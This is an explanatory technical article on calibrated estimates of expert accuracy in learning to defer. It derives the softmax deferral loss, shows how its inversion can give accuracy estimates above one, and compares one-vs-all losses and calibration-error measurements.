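# Calibrated estimates of expert accuracy in learning to defer: softmax, one-vs-all and asymmetric softmax losses

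## Deferral to an expert and what a calibrated estimate is

Learning to defer means training a classifier together with a rule that decides, for each input, whether the classifier or an expert, usually a person, answers. Large online platforms moderate content in roughly this way, with an algorithm filtering out the easy cases and moderators looking at the rest. The name comes from work by David Madras and colleagues in 2018. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave the first training loss for more than two classes that provably leads to the best division of labour, given unlimited data and an unlimited model.

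A system that learns to defer has to estimate the probability that the expert is right on a given input. People may want to use this estimate directly, for instance to decide whether a doctor's reading needs a second opinion. The losses proposed since 2020 differ in whether their estimates are reliable enough for this, and the first of them, the softmax loss, can give estimates above one.

### The deferral problem

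A classifier for images of skin lesions may be able to pass an image to a dermatologist. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) simulated this case with HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images in seven diagnostic categories. A second neural network stood in for the dermatologist. It received details such as the patient's age as well as the image, and it gave the right diagnosis 74% of the time.

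The training data are triples $(x, y, m)$: an image, its true label and the expert's answer. Nobody tells the system where the expert is strong or weak, so it has to work that out from the record of answers. It learns a classifier $h$, which picks one of $K$ labels, and a rejector $r$, which equals 1 where the system defers and 0 where it answers itself. The 0-1 deferral loss counts one error whenever the party that answers is wrong:

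$$\ell(h,r;x,y,m)=\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}+\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\,\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}.$$

To find the rule with the fewest expected errors, fix an input $x$. Write $\eta_k(x)$ for the probability that the true label is $k$, and $a(x)$ for the probability that the expert's answer $M$ equals the true label $Y$, both given $x$. If the system answers $k$, it errs with probability $1-\eta_k(x)$, so its best answer is the most probable label. If it defers, it errs with probability $1-a(x)$. The choice at one input does not constrain the choice at another, so the best rule takes the smaller error everywhere:

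$$\text{defer when}\quad a(x) > \max_k \eta_k(x).$$

At a tie either choice will do.

Suppose a lesion is benign with probability 0.8 and malignant with probability 0.2, so $\eta=(0.8,\,0.2)$. If the dermatologist is right on such images with probability $a=0.6$, the system should answer "benign" itself, because its error rate is 0.2 and deferring would raise it to 0.4. If $a=0.9$, deferring cuts the error rate to 0.1. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a fee for consulting the expert, which is subtracted from $a$ before the comparison. A fee equivalent to 0.15 errors would reduce 0.9 to 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the classifier should keep the image.

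An expert who sees only $x$ cannot be right with probability above 0.8, the probability of the most likely label. Such an expert answers $k$ with some probability $w_k$ that does not depend on the true label, and is therefore right with probability $\sum_k w_k\eta_k$, a weighted average of the $\eta_k$ that cannot exceed the largest of them. So $a=0.9$ implies that the dermatologist knows something the image does not contain, such as the patient's history. This is why Verma and Nalisnick gave their simulated expert extra data.

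The class probabilities sum to one, while $a(x)$ is a separate number between 0 and 1. With several experts, the accuracies $a_j(x)$ need not sum to one. Two dermatologists, for example, may well be right with probabilities 0.9 and 0.85 on the same image. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) give the rule for several experts, which is to defer to the one with the highest accuracy $a_j(x)$ if that accuracy exceeds the largest class probability.

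The rule only requires comparing the expert's accuracy with the largest class probability. With $\eta=(0.8,\,0.2)$, estimates of 0.81 and 0.99 both send the image to the dermatologist. But 0.81 would mean the dermatologist is wrong on nearly one such image in five, and 0.99 on one in a hundred. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar reason for wanting the estimates as well as the decision, which is that whoever triages the cases should know how uncertain the expert's answer is after a deferral.

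### Surrogate losses and consistency

The 0-1 deferral loss has no useful gradient for training a neural network. A tiny change in the network's weights almost never flips a decision, so the loss is flat nearly everywhere and jumps where a decision does flip. Cao and colleagues point out that minimizing it exactly is NP-hard even in simple settings, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Practitioners therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth function of real-valued scores. The network outputs a score $g_k(x)$ for each class and a score $g_\perp(x)$ for deferring, and the system takes the option with the highest score.

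A surrogate is consistent if its minimizer, over all possible functions, also makes the fewest system errors. This guarantee assumes a model that can represent any function of the input, and it concerns the expected loss over the true distribution, which a finite sample only approximates. Mozannar and Sontag warn that little of the guarantee may remain when the model is limited. They cite a result on ordinary two-class problems, which shows that if the classifier must be a straight boundary and the best such boundary makes some errors, training with a convex surrogate can lead to one with arbitrarily high error. They also give an example specific to deferral, with two groups of inputs, an expert who is perfect on the larger group, and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. A line fitted to all the data is likely to separate the labels in neither group. The best system fits the line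 to the smaller group and sends the larger one to the expert, even though that line is a poor classifier overall.

A second limit, which matters more here, is that consistency concerns only which score is highest. At $\eta=(0.8,\,0.2)$ and $a=0.9$, any scores with $g_\perp$ highest give the right decision, regardless of the probability one might derive from $g_\perp$.

### From scores to probabilities

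Two functions do most of the work of turning scores into probabilities. The softmax takes a whole list of scores and returns positive shares that sum to one:

$$\text{softmax}_k(g)=\frac{\exp(g_k)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j)}.$$

The sigmoid takes a single score and returns a number between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(g)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-g)}.$$

For the scores 2, 0 and 1, the softmax gives about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The sigmoid, applied to each score separately, gives about 0.88, 0.50 and 0.73. Raising one score lowers the softmax values of the others but does not change their sigmoid values.

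Whether such an output ends up as the right probability depends on the loss. The log loss charges $-\log q$ when the model gave probability $q$ to what then happened. For a yes-or-no event with true probability $p$, strictly between 0 and 1, the expected log loss of the forecast $q$ and its derivative are

$$R(q)=-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

$$R'(q)=\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

The derivative is negative for $q<p$ and positive for $q>p$, so the only minimum is at $q=p$. With natural logarithms and $p=0.9$, the expected loss is 0.33 for the forecast $q=0.9$, 0.47 for $q=0.99$ and 0.55 for $q=0.6$.

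A loss is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition for any number of classes. Squared error is strictly proper too. Absolute error is not proper. If the true probability is $p=0.9$, a forecast $q$ has expected error $0.9(1-q)+0.1q=0.9-0.8q$, which is lowest at $q=1$, so a model trained on it becomes overconfident.

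When the event is that the expert is right, minimizing the log loss of a sigmoid output over all functions of $x$ gives exactly $a(x)$ at each input. Minimizing the log loss of a softmax output on the labels recovers the class probabilities $\eta(x)$ in the same way. Like consistency, both results assume an unrestricted choice of functions and unlimited data. A real network only approximates these probabilities, so the accuracy of its estimates has to be checked.

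### Calibration and how to measure it

Nobody can observe $a(x)$ for a single image, because the dermatologist is simply right or wrong about it. What one can check is a frequency. Verma and Nalisnick call an estimate $\hat a$ of expert accuracy calibrated if, for every level $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(M=Y \mid \hat a(X)=c\big)=c.$$

If the system's estimates are calibrated, the expert is right on about 70% of the images for which the system estimates the expert's accuracy at 70%. The true $a(x)$ is calibrated, and so is the constant estimate of 0.74 for the simulated dermatologist, even though it doesn't show which images the dermatologist is more likely to get right.

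Real estimates rarely repeat a value exactly, so the usual check groups them into bins. A reliability diagram plots, for each bin, the share of cases in which the expert was right against the mean estimate. Calibrated estimates lie on the diagonal, and a point below it marks overconfidence in the expert. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance between the estimate and the frequency. Its binned version weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of the cases. Here is an invented test set of 100 images:

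| Range of estimates | Images | Mean estimate | Expert right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is $0.2\times0.05+0.3\times0.10+0.5\times0.10=0.09$, or 9%.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Merging all three lowers it to 0.07, the difference between the mean estimate of 0.74 and the expert's accuracy of 0.67, because the underestimate in the lowest bin now cancels part of the overestimate in the others. Errors may already be cancelling in this way within a bin. For example, the top bin could consist of 25 images with an estimate of 0.85, all of which the expert got right, and 25 with an estimate of 0.95, of which the expert got 15 right. The table would be the same, but the gaps for the two halves would be 0.15 and 0.35, and splitting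 the bin would raise the ECE to 0.165.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that averaging within bins never increases the calibration error, sampling noise aside. They also showed that for any choice of bins there is a distribution on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. Binning also underestimated the error in practice, when they tested an image classifier on ImageNet. Measured as the root of the mean squared gap, the error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but with finer bins they found that it was at least twice that.

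Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate the measured calibration error. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that forecasts a probability of one half for an event that happens half the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but with one bin and one observation its measured error is always 0.5, because the event either happened or did not. A model that predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty is also calibrated, but its error on the same test is zero, so noise can affect two calibrated models differently. Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. If an expert is right 74% of the time and each bin holds 200 images, chance alone produces an average gap of roughly 0.025 between a calibrated estimate and the expert's observed accuracy.

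So the choice of bins is a compromise, since too few hide the miscalibration and too many bury it in sampling noise. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, analyzes this tradeoff for forecasts of continuous outcomes. Removing the bins does not fully solve the problem. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a theorem that no estimator of the squared version of ECE is accurate for all distributions. If a model's forecasts fill some interval around one half, errors of about 1/8 remain possible at any sample size. These errors arise for distributions whose outcome frequencies vary wildly as the forecast changes, which Chatterjee and Barber regard as pathological. For ordinary networks an ECE is still informative, mainly for comparing two estimators on the same test set with the same bins, and less so as an absolute figure.

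### The other meaning of "calibrated"

Papers on learning to defer also use the term "calibrated surrogate". A surrogate loss is calibrated if, at each input, bringing its expected value close enough to the minimum also brings the expected 0-1 loss close to its minimum. Verma and Nalisnick explain in their appendix that this condition is necessary for consistency and, over all measurable functions, also sufficient. It is a property of the loss and the decisions it leads to, whereas a trained model is calibrated in the ordinary sense if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Verma and Nalisnick use the ordinary sense in their title and the surrogate sense in their main theorem.

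A loss can lead to correct decisions without providing probability estimates. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is $\max(0,\,1-yu)$ for a label $y=\pm1$ and a score $u$. Its expected value is lowest at $u=1$ whenever the label $+1$ has a probability above one half. The sign of the score is therefore always right, but the score is the same at a probability of 0.6 as at 0.9. The scores from Mozannar and Sontag's loss do contain the expert's accuracy, but recovering it takes some algebra.

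## How the softmax deferral loss of 2020 encodes expert accuracy

Mozannar and Sontag's loss treats deferring as one more class in an ordinary softmax. At the loss's minimum, the softmax probability of deferring is $a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the expert's accuracy, so estimating $a$ requires solving for it.

### Earlier approaches

In rejection learning, an older field, a classifier may decline to answer at a fixed price. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, the work published in 2018 that gave learning to defer its name, replaced the fixed price with the loss of whoever answers next. A model that is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment should still answer, they argued, if the doctor is even worse at them. Their model outputs a probability of deferring, $\pi(x)$, and for two-class problems they minimized

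$$(1-\pi)\times(\text{log loss of the model})+\pi\times(\text{log loss of the expert}).$$

Mozannar and Sontag extended this loss to many classes, replacing the expert's log loss with the expert's 0-1 error, and proved that the resulting loss is not consistent. The classifier that minimizes it outputs the true $\eta$, so its expected log loss is the entropy $H(\eta)=-\sum_k\eta_k\log\eta_k$. The expert's expected loss is $1-a$. The system therefore defers when $H(\eta)\geq 1-a$, whereas it should compare the classifier's error rate with the expert's. For $\eta=(0.8,\,0.2)$, the entropy is 0.50. A dermatologist with $a=0.6$ has an expected loss of 0.4, so the system defers the image to the dermatologist, although the classifier would err on only 20% of such images.

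In practice the mixture loss failed in the opposite direction. Mozannar and Sontag tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who always recognizes the first $k$ classes and guesses on the rest. For $k$ below eight, the system almost never deferred. As the classifier fitted the training data, its loss fell towards zero, while the expert's loss did not change.

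Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, estimated the errors of a network and of doctors separately. The network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Two smaller networks then predicted how likely the grading network and the doctors were to err on each photograph, and the difference between the two predictions decided who graded it. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors alone, 4% for the network alone, and about 3.5% for the best division of the photographs between them. Knowing that the raw outputs of deep networks are poorly calibrated, Raghu and colleagues instead used the network's ranking of the photographs to study where it erred.

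Mozannar and Sontag accept that comparing separately trained estimates is also consistent. They object that a classifier trained without regard to the expert uses limited capacity on cases the expert will handle anyway, as in the example of the two groups and the straight line. Training two networks also takes more data. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and an expert who knew five classes, separate networks reached a system accuracy of 62%, compared with 70% for the joint model.

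So they wanted a consistent loss that trains the classifier and the rejector together. For two classes such losses existed. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (the title uses "calibration" in the surrogate sense), found that they do not carry over easily to more classes. When rejecting has a fixed cost $c$, the right decision depends only on the largest class probability. With three classes the remaining probability can split in many ways, and under the losses they examined the trained rejector changes with the split. For the exponential version, consistency would require the ratio of two constants in the loss to equal both

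$$(K-2)+2\sqrt{(K-1)\tfrac{1-c}{c}}\quad\text{and}\quad 2\sqrt{\tfrac{1-c}{c}}.$$

These agree for $K=2$, but for $K=3$ and $c=0.2$ they are about 6.7 and 4. Ni and colleagues left open whether any loss with a separate rejector could be consistent, and Mozannar and Sontag presented their loss as settling the problem.

### The loss

A single softmax turns the $K$ class scores and the deferral score $g_\perp$ into shares:

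$$p_j(x)=\frac{\exp(g_j(x))}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(g_i(x))+\exp(g_\perp(x))},\qquad j\in\{1,\dots,K,\perp\}.$$

The symmetric softmax loss on a training example $(x,y,m)$ is

$$L=-\log p_y(x)-\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\log p_\perp(x).$$

The first term is the usual log loss on the true label and applies to every example. The second term applies only when the expert is right, and it falls as the deferral output $p_\perp$ grows. If the expert is wrong, the model can bring the loss close to zero by putting almost all the softmax probability on the true label, which leaves little for deferral. If the expert is right, raising either $p_y$ or $p_\perp$ lowers its term, but the two can sum to at most 1, so the lowest possible loss on that example alone is $2\log 2\approx1.39$, at $p_y=p_\perp=1/2$.

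Mozannar and Sontag derived this loss from a more general one for problems in which each option has its own cost. The general loss weights each option's log term by the difference between the highest cost and that option's cost. In the deferral problem, the true label has cost 0, every other label has cost 1, and deferring has cost 0 if the expert is right and 1 otherwise. The true label therefore gets weight 1, the wrong labels get 0, and deferring gets $\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}$. Charusaie and colleagues later replaced the log loss with other multiclass losses. Adapting an existing classifier requires only one extra output unit and a different loss function.

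### The minimizer

Fix an input $x$ and take the expectation over the label and the expert's answer. The label is $k$ with probability $\eta_k$, and the expert is right with probability $a$, so the expected loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\log p_k-a\log p_\perp.$$

The logarithm of each share is its score minus the logarithm of the common denominator. The weights $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ and $a$ add up to $1+a$, so the expected loss equals

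$$(1+a)\log\Big(\sum_{i}\exp(g_i)+\exp(g_\perp)\Big)-\sum_{k}\eta_k g_k-a\,g_\perp.$$

Its derivatives with respect to the scores are

$$(1+a)\,p_k-\eta_k\quad\text{for class }k,\qquad (1+a)\,p_\perp-a\quad\text{for deferring}.$$

The expression is convex in the scores, so it has its minimum where all the derivatives are zero:

$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+a},\qquad p_\perp=\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

(In Mozannar and Sontag's printed proof, the sum under $\exp(g_\perp)$ mistakenly runs over the classes only. Verma and Nalisnick give the full sum in their appendix.) All the shares have the same denominator, so $p_\perp$ is the largest exactly when $a$ exceeds every $\eta_k$. This is the optimal deferral rule, so the loss is consistent.

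The $1+a$ appears because an example on which the expert is right counts twice. Suppose 100 images look the same to the model, 80 of them benign and 20 malignant, and the dermatologist is right on 60. Each image counts once toward its label, and those 60 count again toward deferring. The total is 160, with 80 for "benign", 20 for "malignant" and 60 for deferring. The softmax learns the shares $(0.5,\,0.125,\,0.375)$, as the formula gives for $\eta=(0.8,\,0.2)$ and $a=0.6$. "Benign" has the largest share, so the system answers, which is the right decision because "benign" is correct on 80 of the images and the dermatologist on only 60.

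### Recovering the expert's accuracy

Solving $p_\perp=a/(1+a)$ for $a$ gives the inversion formula, and dividing the class shares by what deferring leaves over gives the class probabilities:

$$a=\frac{p_\perp}{1-p_\perp},\qquad \eta_k=\frac{p_k}{1-p_\perp}.$$

In the example, dividing the outputs by 0.625 gives an accuracy of $0.375/0.625=0.6$ for the dermatologist and probabilities of $0.5/0.625=0.8$ and $0.125/0.625=0.2$ for the two labels. Anyone who took the deferral output of 0.375 as the dermatologist's accuracy would badly underestimate it.

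The formula maps accuracies between 0 and 1 to deferral outputs between 0 and 1/2, so an expert who is always right has $p_\perp=1/2$. Recovering the accuracy from the deferral output magnifies errors, since the slope of $p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$ is $(1+a)^2$ at accuracy $a$. If the network's deferral output is off by 0.01, the estimated accuracy is off by about 0.01 for an expert who is almost always wrong and by about 0.04 for one who is almost always right. The exact minimizer never puts more than half of the softmax on deferring, but a trained network can, which is why Verma and Nalisnick found estimates above one.

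### The weight α

Mozannar and Sontag also proposed a version with a weight $\alpha\geq0$ on the classifier's term wherever the expert is right:

$$L^{\alpha}=-\big(\alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}+\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\big)\log p_y-\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\log p_\perp.$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is the original loss. A smaller $\alpha$ gives less weight to the classifier's errors on examples the expert gets right, so training focuses the classifier on the others.

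The same derivation gives the new minimizer. Examples where the expert is wrong contribute $1-a$ to the total weight of the class terms, and examples where the expert is right contribute $\alpha a$. Deferring still has weight $a$. The total is $1-a+\alpha a+a=1+\alpha a$, so

$$p_\perp=\frac{a}{1+\alpha a}.$$

The usual inversion now returns $a/(1-(1-\alpha)a)$, which equals $a$ only if $\alpha=1$ or $a=0$. The class shares change too. Write $s_k$ for the probability that the expert is right when the true label is $k$. Then

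$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k\,\big(1-(1-\alpha)s_k\big)}{1+\alpha a}.$$

In the earlier example, the dermatologist is right 60% of the time on both benign and malignant lesions. The system should answer "benign" itself.

| $\alpha$ | Share of "benign" | $p_\perp$ | Usual inversion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 1.50 | defer |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.86 | defer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.60 | answer |
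| 2 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.375 | answer |

At $\alpha=0$ the deferral output equals the expert's accuracy $a$, so no inversion is needed. But the class shares add up to $1-a$, so the system defers whenever the expert is right more than half the time, however good the classifier is. Weights above one cause the opposite mistake. With $\alpha=2$ and a dermatologist who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of lesion, the system classifies the image itself when it should defer.

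Someone who knows $\alpha$ can still recover the expert's accuracy, as $a=p_\perp/(1-\alpha p_\perp)$. The class probabilities are harder to recover, because the class outputs also depend on the $s_k$. Suppose the dermatologist is right on 70% of the benign lesions and 20% of the malignant ones, still 60% overall. At $\alpha=0$ the class shares are 0.24 and 0.16, and rescaling them gives a 60% chance that the lesion is benign. That is the chance among the lesions this dermatologist gets wrong, but among all such lesions it is 80%.

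Although Mozannar and Sontag knew that the loss is consistent only at $\alpha=1$, they tuned $\alpha$ because doing so improved accuracy when the model or the data were limited. In 200 trials on synthetic data with two groups, they restricted the model to linear boundaries and gave it an expert who was as accurate as possible on one group. With $\alpha=0$, the system beat separately trained confidences by 6.4 percentage points on average and matched a baseline that was given each example's group. With $\alpha=0.5$ or 1, it only matched the separate confidences, because the model was still trained to fit both groups. On CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.5$ gave a system accuracy of 96.0% against 95.1% for $\alpha=1$ when the expert knew six classes, and 99.0% against 97.7% when the expert knew nine. That expert is perfect on some classes and guesses on the others, so a bias towards deferring does little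 harm. Mozannar and Sontag advised practitioners to try values between 0 and 10 and keep whichever works best on validation data.

A fee for consulting the expert also makes the inversion inaccurate, though the decisions remain correct. In the general loss with costs, deferring to a wrong expert at a fee $c$ has the highest cost of any option, so every wrong label gets weight $c$. Averaged over the expert's answers, each class weight rises from $\eta_k$ to $\eta_k+c(1-a)$, and the weight of deferring falls to $a(1-c)$. With ten classes, a fee of 0.1 and $a=0.5$, the usual inversion gives 0.3 instead of 0.5. The extra weight also flattens the class probabilities, an effect known as label smoothing. According to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), Narasimhan and colleagues identified this effect as a reason classifiers trained with a fee underfit.

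### What the 2020 experiments measured

Mozannar and Sontag tested decisions in their 2020 experiments. They reported the accuracy of the whole system, the accuracy of the classifier and the expert on the cases each handled, and coverage, the share of inputs that the classifier answers itself. On CheXpert, a collection of 224,000 chest X-rays, they chose $\alpha$ for each diagnosis by how well the combined system ranked patients with the condition above those without it. They decided which X-rays to defer by sorting them on $g_\perp$ minus the highest class score, which requires no probabilities. They recalibrated the baselines, one of which compares two confidences, but reported no calibration error for their own model.

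The 2020 loss is consistent, but it can still fail when the model is limited. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) built a problem that a linear classifier and a linear rejector can solve without error, and training with the 2020 loss did not find a good pair.

The 2020 paper did not test whether a trained network's $p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$ matches how often the expert is right. Verma and Nalisnick tested the inversion formula directly in their 2022 study, keeping $\alpha=1$ throughout, the only value for which the formula holds. They describe the study as the first on the calibration of confidence estimates in learning to defer. That may be slightly too strong, since Mozannar and colleagues credit two 2021 papers, by Raman and Yee and by Liu and colleagues, with addressing limitations of the 2020 approach that included calibration.

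## 2022: estimates of expert accuracy above one

Verma and Nalisnick trained a network with the softmax loss and applied the inversion formula to its outputs. For 39.4% of the test images, the formula put the probability that the expert was right above one. Clipping these values to one leaves the estimates overconfident, and using the deferral output directly is worse. Rescaling the estimates on held-out data looks more promising, but apparently nobody has published a test of it.

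### Odds in place of a probability

The formula estimates the expert's accuracy as $\hat a=p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$, the odds of $p_\perp$, which have no upper limit. A deferral output of 0.5 gives an estimate of 1, 0.55 gives 1.22, and 0.8 gives 4. Verma and Nalisnick state as a proposition that the estimate exceeds one, and so cannot be the expert's accuracy, at any input where $p_\perp(x)>1/2$. This follows because $p_\perp$ is then larger than $1-p_\perp$.

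In terms of the scores, the estimate is

$$\hat a=\frac{\exp(g_\perp)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(g_k)}.$$

The estimate of expert accuracy exceeds one when $\exp(g_\perp)$ is greater than the sum of the class terms, but the system defers whenever $\exp(g_\perp)$ is greater than the largest of them. The system therefore defers every image whose estimate is above one, so all the invalid estimates are for images on which someone is about to rely on the expert. The estimated class probabilities, $\exp(g_k)/\sum_i\exp(g_i)$, always sum to one.

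### Correct decisions from invalid estimates

These invalid estimates are compatible with the proof that the loss is consistent. At the exact minimum, $p_\perp=a/(1+a)$, which never exceeds 1/2, and the inversion returns the true accuracy. But the softmax can output any $p_\perp$ between 0 and 1, and a correct deferral only requires $p_\perp$ to be the largest softmax output. In the master's thesis *On the Calibration of Learning to Defer Systems*, Verma (2022) points out that correct probabilities are sufficient but not necessary for the best decisions. Verma attributes the invalid values to estimation error, meaning that a network trained on finite data does not reach the exact minimum.

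Verma and Nalisnick illustrate this with an expert who is always right and a two-class problem in which the image gives no information about the label. Here $a=1$ and $\eta=(1/2,\,1/2)$, so the ideal softmax output is $(1/4,\,1/4,\,1/2)$. They remark that, intuitively, deferring should get nearly all of the softmax probability, since the expert is perfect and the classifier useless. They suggest that training may find such solutions, which defer correctly but do not minimize the loss.

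The expected loss shows how far such a solution can plausibly deviate. In this example, this loss is $-\log p_1-\log p_\perp$ when the two classes have equal shares.

| Softmax output | Estimate of $a$ | Expected loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.225, 0.225, 0.55) | 1.22 | 0.01 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) | 9 | 1.02 |

All four outputs lead to the same correct decision. The loss strongly penalizes the last one, but an estimate of 1.22 adds only 0.01 to the expected loss, a difference that noise in a finite sample can easily hide.

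Cao and colleagues attribute the estimates above one to the general overconfidence of deep networks. The network's uncertainty about the label may also contribute. Suppose that on training images the expert got right, a ten-class network has learned a score of 5 for the true class, 5 for deferring and 0 for the other classes. The estimate of expert accuracy is then 0.94. On a new image of the same kind, the network may be less sure of the class and give scores of 4 and 3 to two similar classes, while the deferral score stays at 5. Although the expert has not changed, the estimate rises to 1.79.

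### How the inversion magnifies errors

The slope of the inversion formula is $1/(1-p_\perp)^2$. At the minimum, this equals $(1+a)^2$, which is close to 4 for an expert who is almost always right. For example, an output of 0.52 instead of 0.50 raises the estimate from 1 to 1.083.

The slope also increases with $p_\perp$, so overestimates of $p_\perp$ are amplified more than underestimates. At $a=1$, an output that is 0.1 too high gives an estimate of 1.5 and one that is 0.1 too low gives 0.67, for an average of 1.08. So even if the network's errors in $p_\perp$ cancel out, the inverted estimates are too high on average.

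The estimate can exceed one even when the expert is imperfect. For an expert with accuracy $a=0.75$, the ideal deferral output is 0.43, and overestimating it by just over 0.07 pushes the estimate past one.

### The CIFAR-10 simulation

Verma and Nalisnick used a simulated expert of this kind to measure how often this happens. On CIFAR-10, the expert was right 75% of the time on five of the ten classes and 20% of the time on the other five. They call the 20% random, although a uniform guess among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. They trained a 28-layer network without data augmentation, held out a tenth of the training images for validation, and stopped once the validation loss had not improved for 20 epochs.

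The ideal deferral outputs are 0.43 for the five classes the expert knows better and 0.17 for the others, so no estimate should come near one. But the estimate was above one on 3,940 of the 10,000 test images. If all of these images belonged to the five classes the expert knows better, they would make up nearly four fifths of the test images in those classes. The axis of Verma's histogram of the estimates runs to about 4, which corresponds to a deferral output of 0.8.

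After clipping, the expected calibration error was 7.58%, and the reliability diagram showed overconfidence in the expert. A model trained on the same data with a one-vs-all loss had an error of 3.01%. Verma and Nalisnick also plotted the estimated risk of relying on the expert, $1-\hat a$. The true risk in the simulation is either 0.25 or 0.8, but the clipped estimates had a peak at zero. For a large share of the images, a user would therefore have seen an estimate of no risk when the expert was wrong at least a quarter of the time.

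If anything, the calibration error of 7.58% is too low for an expert with the stated skill. The expert's skill depends only on the class, so the expert should be right at most about 75% of the time on any large group of images with the same estimate. If clipping sets the estimate to one on 39.4% of the images, those images alone should contribute at least $0.394\times0.25$, or 9.9 percentage points, to the calibration error. The two figures may come from different training runs, or some of the expert's simulated mistakes may have been random guesses that happened to be right. The 39.4% is specific to one simulation, and data augmentation, which usually reduces overfitting, might have lowered it.

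### Clipping in practice

Clipping an estimate above one to 1 always brings it closer to the true accuracy, which is at most one. But the clipped value is exact only for a perfect expert, and clipping leaves estimates below one unchanged, even when they are wrong. It also removes the difference between estimates such as 1.1 and 3, which both become 1.

Cao and colleagues clipped the softmax estimates in their own experiments and applied no further correction, because they wanted to compare the losses themselves. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their simulated expert knew 20, 40 or 60 classes and guessed on the rest. The calibration error of the clipped estimates grew with the number of classes the expert knew:

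| Classes the expert knows | ECE, expert 75% accurate on them | ECE, expert 94% accurate on them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| 40 | 12.8% | 9.2% |
| 60 | 18.7% | 11.1% |

Values clipped to one cannot explain all of this error. If every image from the 60 known classes had an estimate of one, these images would add 15 points to the error for the 75% expert and 3.6 for the 94% expert. The rest must come from other estimates, such as high values on classes where the expert only guesses.

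With experts based on real human answers, the clipped estimates had an error of 4.0% on tweets labelled for hate speech and 22.9% on ImageNet-16H, a set of noisy photographs. In the same paper, Cao and colleagues proved that every bounded estimator for this loss is, like the clipped estimate, a patched version of the unbounded one.

On the skin lesion images of HAM10000, Verma and Nalisnick compared the distribution of the estimated risks with that of the simulated dermatologist's true risks. They used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in values needed to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 26.7 for the clipped softmax estimates and 8.0 for the one-vs-all estimates, evidently in percentage points. It uses the most favourable pairing of estimated and true risks instead of pairing them by image, so the average error on individual images must be at least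 as large.

### The deferral output as a stand-in

The deferral output $p_\perp$ always lies between 0 and 1, and it rises with the expert's accuracy. Verma and Nalisnick therefore tested whether it could serve as the estimate without inversion. They used another simulated expert on CIFAR-10, who always recognized seven classes and guessed on the other three. The calibration error of $p_\perp$ was 37.15%, compared with 3.32% for the inverted estimate. When they replaced the training labels with random ones but kept the expert's knowledge of them, the errors were 39.06% and 2.07%.

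Better training could not have fixed this. Even at the exact minimum, $p_\perp$ falls short of the expert's accuracy by

$$a-\frac{a}{1+a}=\frac{a^2}{1+a}.$$

The gap is 0.5 for a perfect expert and 0.009 for one who is right 10% of the time. For an expert who is perfect on seven of ten classes and guesses on the rest, the average gap is about 35%, close to the measured 37.15%. With random labels, the image gives no information about whether the expert knows the class, so $a=0.73$ everywhere and the gap should be 31%. The measured error was larger, and Verma and Nalisnick do not discuss why. When the expert guessed on every class, the error of $p_\perp$ was only 0.04% with random labels and 2.83% with the real ones, because the gap is close to zero for a poor expert.

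The inverted estimate looks good in this experiment partly because of the choice of expert. The expert's true accuracy on the seven classes is exactly one, so clipping an estimate of 1.5 to 1 removes the error. The first simulation is a harder test because its expert is right 75% of the time.

### Recalibration on held-out data

Cao and colleagues object that a clipped value of one is still too high, and that choosing a lower cap requires knowing the expert's accuracy. Held-out data could provide such a cap. If the expert is right on 75% of the validation images with estimates above one, 0.75 is a better value for them than 1.

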